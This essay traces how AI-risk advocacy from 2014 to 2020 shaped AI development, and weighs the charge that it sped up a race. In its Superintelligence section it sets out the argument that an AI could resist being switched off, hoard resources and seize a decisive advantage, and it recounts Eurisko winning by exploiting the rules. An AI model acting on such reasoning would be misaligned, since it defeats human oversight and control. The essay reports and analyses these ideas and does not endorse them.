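# How Much Early AI-Risk Advocacy Changed the Course of AI Development

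## What AI-risk advocates did between 2014 and 2020

AI-risk advocacy is the effort to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that they should do something about it. The worry is about as old as the computer, but for half a century it was held mostly by novelists and a few scientists. Between 2014 and 2020, a small group of philosophers, researchers, donors and entrepreneurs brought it to universities, AI companies and governments. They published books and open letters, held conferences, founded research centres and gave several million dollars in grants.

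People still disagree about the effects of this advocacy. Some credit the advocates with making AI companies take safety seriously. Others think that AI would have developed in the same way without them because of chips, algorithms and money, or that the advocates helped start the race they feared. To judge between these views, readers need to know what the advocates did and what the field looked like when they began.

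### The field in 2014

AI was advancing faster than experts had expected. Around 2010, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to overtake older methods of recognising speech and images. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, attributes these gains to plentiful data and cheap video-game processors rather than a major theoretical breakthrough. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) predicted that machines would need at least twenty years to be able to describe the content of a picture. The next month, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Still, robots could barely open doors, and the large language models behind today's chatbots were years away.

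Most researchers thought talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was premature at best. In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped to run it, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Five years later Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". He disagreed with Bostrom mostly about timing. He accepted that the field would one day have to face these questions, but doubted that anyone could usefully work on them yet.

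Surveys give a less dismissive picture. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 poll in which experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Bostrom had an obvious interest in the subject, and Khatchadourian calls such polls unscientific. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked about the risk argument more directly. About 63 percent rated work on the problem as less valuable, at that time, than work on the field's other problems. Yet 47 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority, and only 11 percent wanted it to have less. Advocates had already been active for two years, so the figures can't show what researchers thought in 2014. They do suggest that many researchers thought the danger might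 be real and should be studied, but preferred to leave that work to others.

### The organisations and their money

The advocates worked through a handful of organisations that shared founders, staff and donors.

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that MIRI's first official mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Its founders only later turned to warning about unfriendly ones. The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were the key funders of this early scene. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (risk that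 could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) launched at Cambridge in 2013. Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded it, with seed money from Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston in 2014 with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others. Its largest donor in these years was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

Two more organizations took up AI risk as funding grew. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, came out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It moved AI risk close to the top of its priorities in 2016. In August of that year, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks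 of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.5 million, its largest grant in the field until then, and names the Future of Life Institute and Britain's Leverhulme Trust as the other funders.

Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money or time can do the most good. Bostrom had given a reason to rank preventing extinction high among their priorities. In Khatchadourian's retelling, if there is a one percent chance that trillions of digital minds will one day flourish across the cosmos, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has reason to fund research on remote dangers that an ordinary foundation would pass over, though a skeptic will suspect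 that the conclusion depends entirely on the huge number of imagined beneficiaries.

### *Superintelligence*

The central claim of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published on 3 July 2014, is that a machine much more intelligent than people could take control of the future from them, and that people must learn to control such a machine before they build one. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page begins by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans are weaker but have cleverer brains, and gorillas' survival now depends on human choices. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence would put humans in the gorillas' position.

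Three further steps turn the comparison into a warning. The first is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine that can design better machines could improve itself repeatedly and soon far exceed human ability. The second is the claim that a machine with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom's illustration was Eurisko, a program from 1981 that learned to play a naval war game. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships, since its only goal was to win and nothing in that goal ruled this out. The third is Bostrom's fear that the control problem, getting a superintelligent machine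 to do what people want, might take longer to solve than building the machine. He also feared that there might be little warning, because the step from a dull human mind to a brilliant one could be technically trivial.

Critics could dispute several parts of the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Researchers on the AAAI panel had asked whether intelligence is a single quantity that can rise rapidly, whether software can make deep changes to itself without breaking, and whether a machine could skip the slow process of learning from experience. Nobody could settle these questions in 2014, and Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

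Hardly any of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was new. Khatchadourian judged that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. The book brought those ideas to a new audience in 2014. It became a *New York Times* best-seller, Bill Gates recommended it, and Musk told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

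### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Six months later the Future of Life Institute brought the two camps together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. No journalists attended, and the rules barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year before, as well as Horvitz, Russell and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Superintelligence took up only part of the programme. Other sessions covered jobs, law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session titled "Intelligence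 explosion: science or fiction?"

The meeting produced an open letter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its wording is mild, with no mention of extinction or superintelligence. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and they recommended research to make it robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed research topics, from economics and law to computer security.

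On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, along with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The total later passed 8,000, according to the letter's text, and the counter on the Future of Life Institute's page stands at 11,251. Who signed matters more than how many, because the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, as well as Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and soon to co-found OpenAI, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

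Etzioni, who had spoken of a Frankenstein complex, also signed, so a signature is very weak evidence that someone feared a catastrophe. The organisers had found wording that a sceptic could accept, and this made AI safety research respectable even though they had not won the argument about superintelligence.

### Musk's gift and the grants

Later that month Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015), the institute's announcement of the grants, credits the letter with prompting his donation. The letter can only be part of the explanation, because Musk had promoted Bostrom's book before the letter existed, spoke at the conference, and was already an adviser to the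 Cambridge centre. The letter did not create his concern, but it may have persuaded him that researchers would take the money.

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million in a first round of grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that the good proposals needed more than that, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years and keep $4 million of Musk's money for later. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now lists the first round at $6.5 million.

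The projects varied in subject and size. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford worked on systems that learn people's preferences by watching their behavior. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned, that is, pursuing the goals people intend. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions, and other teams studied autonomous weapons and the economics of automation. The largest single item in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) was £1 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a much smaller sum of $49,310 for a project on forecasting AI, about enough to fund one part-time researcher for a year.

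These sums were small. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes that many projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. In the same period, Russell told Khatchadourian that people were putting billions of dollars into making AI more capable. If the grants changed the course of AI, they did so by drawing people and attention to AI risk rather than through the amount spent.

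The circle of grant-makers was also small. The Future of Humanity Institute helped evaluate proposals in a competition that awarded it money. Daniel Dewey, one of its researchers, helped run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy to direct its AI grants. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Because so few people held so many roles, it is often possible to show that advocacy as a whole lay behind an event, but not which organisation's efforts made the difference.

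### The Asilomar Principles and *Human Compatible*

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, and sought agreement on something more specific than a call for research. The staff condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups debate the wording at the meeting. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

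Much of the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concerns matters that few people would dispute, such as privacy, shared prosperity and the ability to find out why a system caused harm. Several items go well beyond the 2015 letter:

- Teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (principle 5).
- Planning for catastrophic or existential risks should match their expected impact (21).
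- Systems that improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures (22).
- Superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation (23).

The principles were not binding and included no way to check whether signatories followed them. The text lists about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories, while the page's counter shows 5,720. Some signatories had doubts here too. Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger and distracted from job loss and terrorism.

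Russell's *Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019. Unlike Bostrom, an outsider to computer science, Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, and he argued that the danger lay in the field's ordinary practice. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and build it to pursue that objective as well as it can. If the objective leaves out anything that people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. Russell proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so would suggest that it was about to do something they did not want.

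### Telling the effects of advocacy apart

*Human Compatible* was both a warning to the public and a proposal for research that Russell's centre at Berkeley was already doing. Advocacy and research overlapped in this way throughout the period. Here, advocacy means persuasion through books, letters, conferences, and grants to the extent that they draw people to the subject. Technical safety work means research on making AI systems do what people intend, such as the experiments that followed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. Many people did both. Paul Christiano, for instance, signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student and later developed training methods at OpenAI.

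The distinction between advocacy and technical work is still useful. If a safety technique made chatbots more useful, that is an effect of technical work, and advocacy deserves credit only to the extent that the research would not have happened without the persuasion. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) uses a broader definition of activism that includes the founding of new fields and organisations, along with strikes, boycotts and the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Under that definition, almost everything the AI community did about ethics counts as an achievement of activists, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of persuasion about catastrophic risk.

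A claim that advocacy changed something is a claim about what would have happened without it. The effect of a grant, for example, is the difference between the research the grantee did and whatever would have taken its place. Often the difference is a matter of timing. If someone else would have done the same research two years later, the grant made it happen two years sooner.

Open Philanthropy tried to estimate what difference the 2015 grants made. Its staff identified nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight other grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. The staff also worried that some academics had relabelled existing research as safety work. These are low-confidence guesses by a funder looking back on a programme it had helped to pay for, but they address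 the right question, which is what would have happened without the grants. Three tests help with events larger than a research grant.

Open Philanthropy's review describes one documented link between advocacy and decisions at government research agencies, and one that is only suspected. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 letter, and Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The reviewers also suspected that publicity around the grants contributed to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but they had no specific information to support this. Even documented links need to be treated with care, because advocates like to take credit and donors like to give flattering reasons for their decisions.

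The AAAI panel met five years before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book cannot be why the profession first looked at the question. Changes that came after the advocacy were not necessarily caused by it either. Researchers were far more willing to discuss superintelligence in Puerto Rico than they had been in 2009, but deep learning had started to work between the two meetings, and that alone would have changed some minds.

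Evidence is hardest to find on whether someone else would have done the same soon afterwards. The idea that AI might be dangerous did not depend on Bostrom's circle. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published a version of it in 1960, and the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in 2004, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But Wiener's warning did not lead to a research programme, and more than half a century passed before anybody held a grant competition, so the idea alone was not enough to get people organised. Bostrom himself holds that unless technological development effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important capability that is possible. If he is right, advocates who fell short of stopping AI could still affect when it arrived, who built it and how carefully, but not whether it came.

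## The charge that advocacy sped up the race

Some of the harshest critics of early AI-risk advocacy are advocates themselves. They argue that the people who warned about superintelligence persuaded a few listeners to try to build it, and then helped them.

Their main example is OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers launched in December 2015 as a non-profit lab that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In a 2021 Twitter thread, Yudkowsky wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody who took part could reasonably claim to have done anything else in their life that mattered by comparison. He argued that AI developers had been starting to cooperate, and that OpenAI turned AI development into a contest over who would own the technology.

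Altman, by then the head of OpenAI, gave a different account in February 2023, about two months after the company released ChatGPT. He posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

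Each version suits its author. Yudkowsky had spent years telling talented people about AGI and had introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. Dating the harm from OpenAI's launch puts the blame on Musk and Altman rather than on the warnings that had moved them. Altman was answering his company's best-known critic, and by crediting him with inspiring OpenAI, he made the company look like a natural product of the safety movement. Neither man was writing careful history. Altman's account is good evidence of why he helped start OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of who did most to accelerate the field.

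### How a warning can speed things up

Warnings about AI could speed up its development in at least four ways. Ambitious people could learn from them that AGI is possible, and could infer that whoever builds it first may gain decisive power. The warnings could also bring money and talent to labs that promise safety, and lead worried researchers to improve AI systems.

Anyone who argues that AGI would be dangerous must first argue that it could exist, and in the 2000s few computer scientists took that possibility seriously. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, points out that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first met the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. But Yudkowsky then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and did not think it was a threat. Legg's case shows that enthusiasm for AGI spread through this circle, which is not quite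 the same as a warning backfiring. By 2021, the suspicion that advocacy had sped up the race was common enough for Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, to raise it in an interview. He said that the scientist Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the claim, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with it much.

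The argument about decisive power comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and it depends on how quickly machines improve once they reach human level. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If machines take ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, the rival will stay close behind and can copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. If they take a week, the leader will have a superintelligence while the rival is still six months short of human level, and the leader could use it to stop the rival from ever finishing. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world.

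Bostrom meant this as a reason for care, and he warned that rivals in a race would skimp on safety. But a reader who trusts himself more than his competitors can accept the whole argument and conclude that he should build the machine first. Grace (2022) observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear someone will build a machine that seizes the world could respond by building one that seizes it earlier, without destroying it. They could also try to stop people from building such machines at all, an option she thinks is obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration. Some advocates saw the problem early. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* recommends cooperation between governments but expresses hesitation about publicising the idea of an arms race, in case doing so accelerates one. So far AI has advanced more gradually than the one-week scenario requires,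 but the labs' founders chose their course before anyone could know that.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant equaled 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI had received, which TechCrunch later put at about $133 million. 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's main careers service, also advertised jobs at OpenAI, including some unrelated to safety. It is unclear how much difference this support made. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and Tallinn, who has put money into AI companies himself, argues that well-known founders can easily raise funds elsewhere. If the grant mattered, it probably did so by keeping a young lab going or by assuring worried researchers that they could work there with a clear conscience.

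Those researchers could then speed up AI through their own work. Someone who wants to learn how to control powerful models has a reason to build powerful models to practise on. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. This happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards output that people prefer.

### Ngo's account of a plan in reverse

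Richard Ngo makes the fullest version of the charge in *What just happened?* (2026), part of a series of essays on the past decade of alignment research. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked at OpenAI from 2021, and he counts himself among the people he criticises.

He starts from the premise that the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. That plan allowed for some acceleration of capabilities. If people need an alignment method before AGI arrives, work that brings the method forward by three years and AGI by one leaves them two years better off. With those figures swapped, the work leaves them two years worse off, even if the researchers sincerely call it safety research.

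Ngo thinks people who called themselves alignment researchers did much of the work that turned language models into powerful products at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and made far less progress on controlling a superintelligence. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. Although the word mirrors "optimization", he is not claiming that anyone brought about the worst possible result.

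Part of his explanation is that people in the field justified their choices by arguing that things would have gone worse otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a researcher who wants to join a prestigious lab can always imagine a future in which joining helps.

Ngo's main example is the argument from overhang. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could let AI advance suddenly once someone uses it. Using up that potential now might make later progress slower and safer. Christiano wrote that he would much prefer the training of a transformative AI system to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because he expected that slowing the growth of spending now would mean faster growth later, from a lower base. Ngo replies that this works only if something else holds AI back in the meantime. People used the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment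 and greater public awareness of AI, in each case assuming that some other shortage would slow progress. The most plausible limit was the supply of chips, but companies are now investing heavily in those too. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

Altman also used the overhang argument. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. Later Ngo heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would produce far more computing power. This shocked Ngo, who concluded that he had been avoiding the possibility that Altman did not mean what he said. He thinks the whole community had this weakness, and that its reluctance to criticise powerful people let bad arguments persist. Years earlier he had downvoted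 a forum post on the subject because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Ngo thinks these choices reflect a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contributes so much that the outcome arrives sooner. His central example is the email in which Altman, doubting that anyone could stop AI, proposed to Musk that somebody other than Google should build it first. He sees the same habit in Open Philanthropy, which meant to add a small fraction to OpenAI's budget but may have supplied a fifth of its donations. The habit has continued since then. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* discusses Tegmark's more recent division of the AI safety community into two camps, one of which holds that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should therefore build it first.

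This part of Ngo's argument shows a problem with asking what difference each person made. If two labs are about to release a risky product, and each correctly expects the other to go ahead anyway, each can truthfully say that its own decision changes nothing. Yet there would be no release if both held back. Ngo thinks the race often worked this way, because the "someone else" who would otherwise have launched a chatbot was often another researcher who had entered the field out of concern about AI and was making the same calculation. If so, an estimate should cover the advocates' combined effect, because adding up their separate effects will give too low a figure. The combined effect may still have been modest, since plenty of people at Google and elsewhere were building language models without any such concern.

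Ngo also draws a comparison with the First World War, imagining a group of people who see it coming in 1905. They talk so much about the devastation modern weapons will cause that several great powers set up research departments. Some of the group's leaders join these departments to work on aiming, hoping to spare civilians, and the weapons become so accurate that investors rush in. By then nobody can tell which members are trying to prevent a war and which have found a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do.

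Still, Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has made the world worse off, because he says he cannot reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is confident in the narrower claim that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

The difference affects how much Ngo's essays can prove. They are good evidence of how people inside the labs rationalized their decisions, because he was there and admits to having done it himself. They are much weaker evidence of how many years sooner AGI will arrive. Ngo also does not weigh the extra speed against whatever the safety work achieved, which is the main complaint of Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. The narrower claim also depends on the larger one more than Ngo allows, because saying that the field pushed in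 the wrong direction requires comparing the world with one in which the field did not exist. If today's models would have been much harder to control in that world, some of the researchers who look self-deceived were right. Sincerity is also hard to judge, because an honest researcher who misjudged the future would leave much the same record as one who was making excuses.

Ngo also has a stake in the argument. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions, and he regards it as the only branch of alignment that is reliably good to promote. He concedes that readers could accuse him of arguing out of self-interest, but adds that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field.

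### Dai's older quarrel with MIRI

Dai thinks the mistake came earlier. An early thinker about digital currency, he had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004. He criticizes MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to have a small team build a "Friendly AI" powerful enough to alter the world. Dai thinks people could have seen at the time that the plan was bad, even if alignment turned out to be easy. The team would have relied on its own untested philosophy of what is good. Because it could not have found every hidden flaw, it would have been either too cautious to launch the AI or reckless enough to launch it anyway. Success would have given a few people power over everyone else, most of whom would have refused if asked. Dai also says anyone could have foreseen that the plan would draw rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI into a race, and that it left people calling for a pause short of attention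 and money.

Other members of the forum where Dai published this disputed that MIRI ever had such a plan. One, who had spent hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered them trying to solve the technical problem, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. The evidence supports Dai for the early years. In a video online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" was his institute. But in early 2013 MIRI changed its mission to building such a machine only "as necessary", so it was already less committed to the plan at the date Dai gives.

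Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the most useful reply, which he described as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He said that Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI with his warnings about superintelligence. Byrnes doubts that the attempt to build one did much to start a race. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, and DeepMind took a quite different technical approach. Byrnes thinks the warnings probably did bring superintelligence closer, but they also built the field of alignment, and he leans towards supporting them on principle because people whose lives are at risk ought to know.

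This is awkward for Dai, because in 2004 he urged Yudkowsky's institute to put more of its resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", the activity more likely, on Byrnes's account, to have sped up the race. Dai also wanted work on raising human intelligence to come first. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI drew support away from that work, but admits he has no direct evidence.

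### What safety researchers told FAR AI

Others in AI safety share Ngo and Dai's doubts. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was what big mistakes their community had made. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three said the community was too cosy with the companies. Daniel Filan remarked that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world" and counted creating hype about AI among its big mistakes.

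The interviewer picked people partly for the variety of their opinions, nobody from MIRI was available, and the five are only those who happened to bring the subject up, so "five out of 17" shouldn't be read as a poll result. Other complaints were more common. Nine people thought the community relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight found it too insular.

Some answers also point the other way. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got policymakers' attention. Three interviewees thought the community had done too little to win over the public and get laws passed, because it had long underrated what such work could achieve. Holly Elmore objected to the hope of solving the problem through back-room influence at AI companies, and Ngo, one of the 17, said the movement was too keen on acquiring money and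 power.

These answers suggest narrowing the charge from warnings in general to the order in which advocates approached people. Advocates went first to the entrepreneurs, investors and leading researchers best able to build AGI, and only later to the voters and officials who might have restrained them. The closed conference in Puerto Rico fits this description.

### Was there a better course?

Perhaps nobody could have warned about AGI without prompting some people to race to build it. A reader of Ngo's essays argued that when people hear how much AGI matters, a few will always try to build it, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they think winning will let them reduce the danger. Almost nobody who read *Superintelligence* went on to start an AI lab, but two or three founders are enough for a race. The same reader pointed out that improving AI was much easier than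 aligning it, especially when the systems were weak. Almost any effort that drew clever people to the subject would therefore have produced more progress on capabilities than on alignment, and that imbalance would not prove that anyone had made a mistake.

This is a fair defence of publishing a warning, but a less convincing defence of what some advocates did next. An author cannot control which readers will misunderstand a book, but Open Philanthropy could have kept its $30 million, and researchers who disagreed with OpenAI could have stayed away or criticised it in public. Some people did take other courses, though these had drawbacks. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, partly for fear of helping others build more capable AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of FAR AI's interviewees, thought that groups like MIRI had been too secretive. According to the published discussion of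 her complaint, secret work gets little outside feedback and may be poor for that reason.

Decisions not to advance AI capabilities also tend to go unrecorded. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, told Ngo that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable. One was to give the models space to work through a problem, as people do with pen and paper. The group wrote up none of these ideas and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks that if they had pursued them, the group might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead it struggled to keep staff and find money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", he wrote. He added that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it, but would probably never have heard of him if he had refused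 to join.

A historian can count the labs that people worried about AI risk founded and the papers they published, but not the companies they decided against starting or the ideas they kept to themselves, so advocates may seem to have sped up AI development more than they did. The lack of credit for holding back also changes behaviour, because people who act gain the money and reputation to act again, while those who hold back go unnoticed. Kulveit's point therefore supports part of Ngo's diagnosis but also weakens the evidence for it.

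Correcting the record is difficult because anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and suppressed it. One reader suggested that researchers publish a coded fingerprint of each idea and reveal the text once others had found it. Another had considered doing this but gave up, because showing that an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Even when a case is well attested, the effect of withholding the idea is hard to measure. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Others found it anyway, and nobody can say how much, if at all, the silence delayed it.

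## The defence that advocacy made AI development safer

People who defend the early advocates usually start by arguing that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, because chips were getting cheaper and large companies were hiring. On this view, the advocates could change only who built it and how ready everyone else was, and they did rather well. They got people who take the risk seriously into the labs, started a research field years before anyone urgently needed one, and gave governments ideas to use once officials began to care.

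To argue that advocacy made AI development safer, one reader of Ngo's essay *What just happened?* imagined that, fifteen years ago, everyone worried about AI had given up any work that might speed it up. Google, Facebook and university researchers would have carried on, only more slowly. When AI became dangerous, no lab's chief executive would have spoken publicly about the danger, and anyone who raised it with a senator would "look like a total outsider". The extra years might not have helped much, because safety researchers would have been afraid to work on anything that made AI more capable, and the labs would have had little reason to adopt their findings.

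DeepMind provides a small example of what insiders could change. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls that the company told researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and move on to health or climate. Colleagues lobbied for months before the company became less hostile to staff acknowledging the risk in public. The resistance came from middle managers and weakened as respected researchers who cared about safety joined. This is one person's memory, and it concerns what employees could say rather than what DeepMind built. Geoffrey Irving was one of the researchers who helped, but Ngo also credits him with getting DeepMind to build large language models in earnest, so his influence can be cited both for and against the defence.

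### What AI workers won

Belfield's survey of 2013–2019 activism by AI researchers and technology workers is the most systematic evidence for the defence. He worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped found, so he was describing a movement he belonged to.

His list of successes covers much more than catastrophic risk. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got the United Nations forum on inhumane weapons to take up the subject in 2013. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because one of its centres had links with an arms company, and the institute soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

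Under safety and ethics, Belfield lists the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, a series of new research groups, and contributions to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. These are weaker evidence of influence than Maven, where employees made a demand and the company changed its plans within three months. A conference or new institute shows that people organised, but not that a lab or government acted differently as a result. The new groups include OpenAI, whose launch Yudkowsky considers a disaster.

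Belfield offers two explanations for the successes. The first is that AI researchers formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should achieve. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such groups tend to persuade governments when an issue is new and confusing, when they can reach the people in charge, and when they are more united than their opponents. Starting early also helps. Researchers who discussed "beneficial AI" in 2015, for example, could shape the vocabulary officials later used in their strategies.

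The other explanation is bargaining power. Companies needed AI specialists and could not easily replace them, so people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should refuse to work for companies whose outcomes they disliked, because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Some apparently did. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general.

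Belfield expected both advantages to come under pressure. The issue would lose its novelty and become more political, and the terms of the debate would become harder to change. Universities were training more specialists, though demand might keep up with them. Newcomers who had not all attended the same few conferences might also be less united. He concluded that the opportunity for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear.

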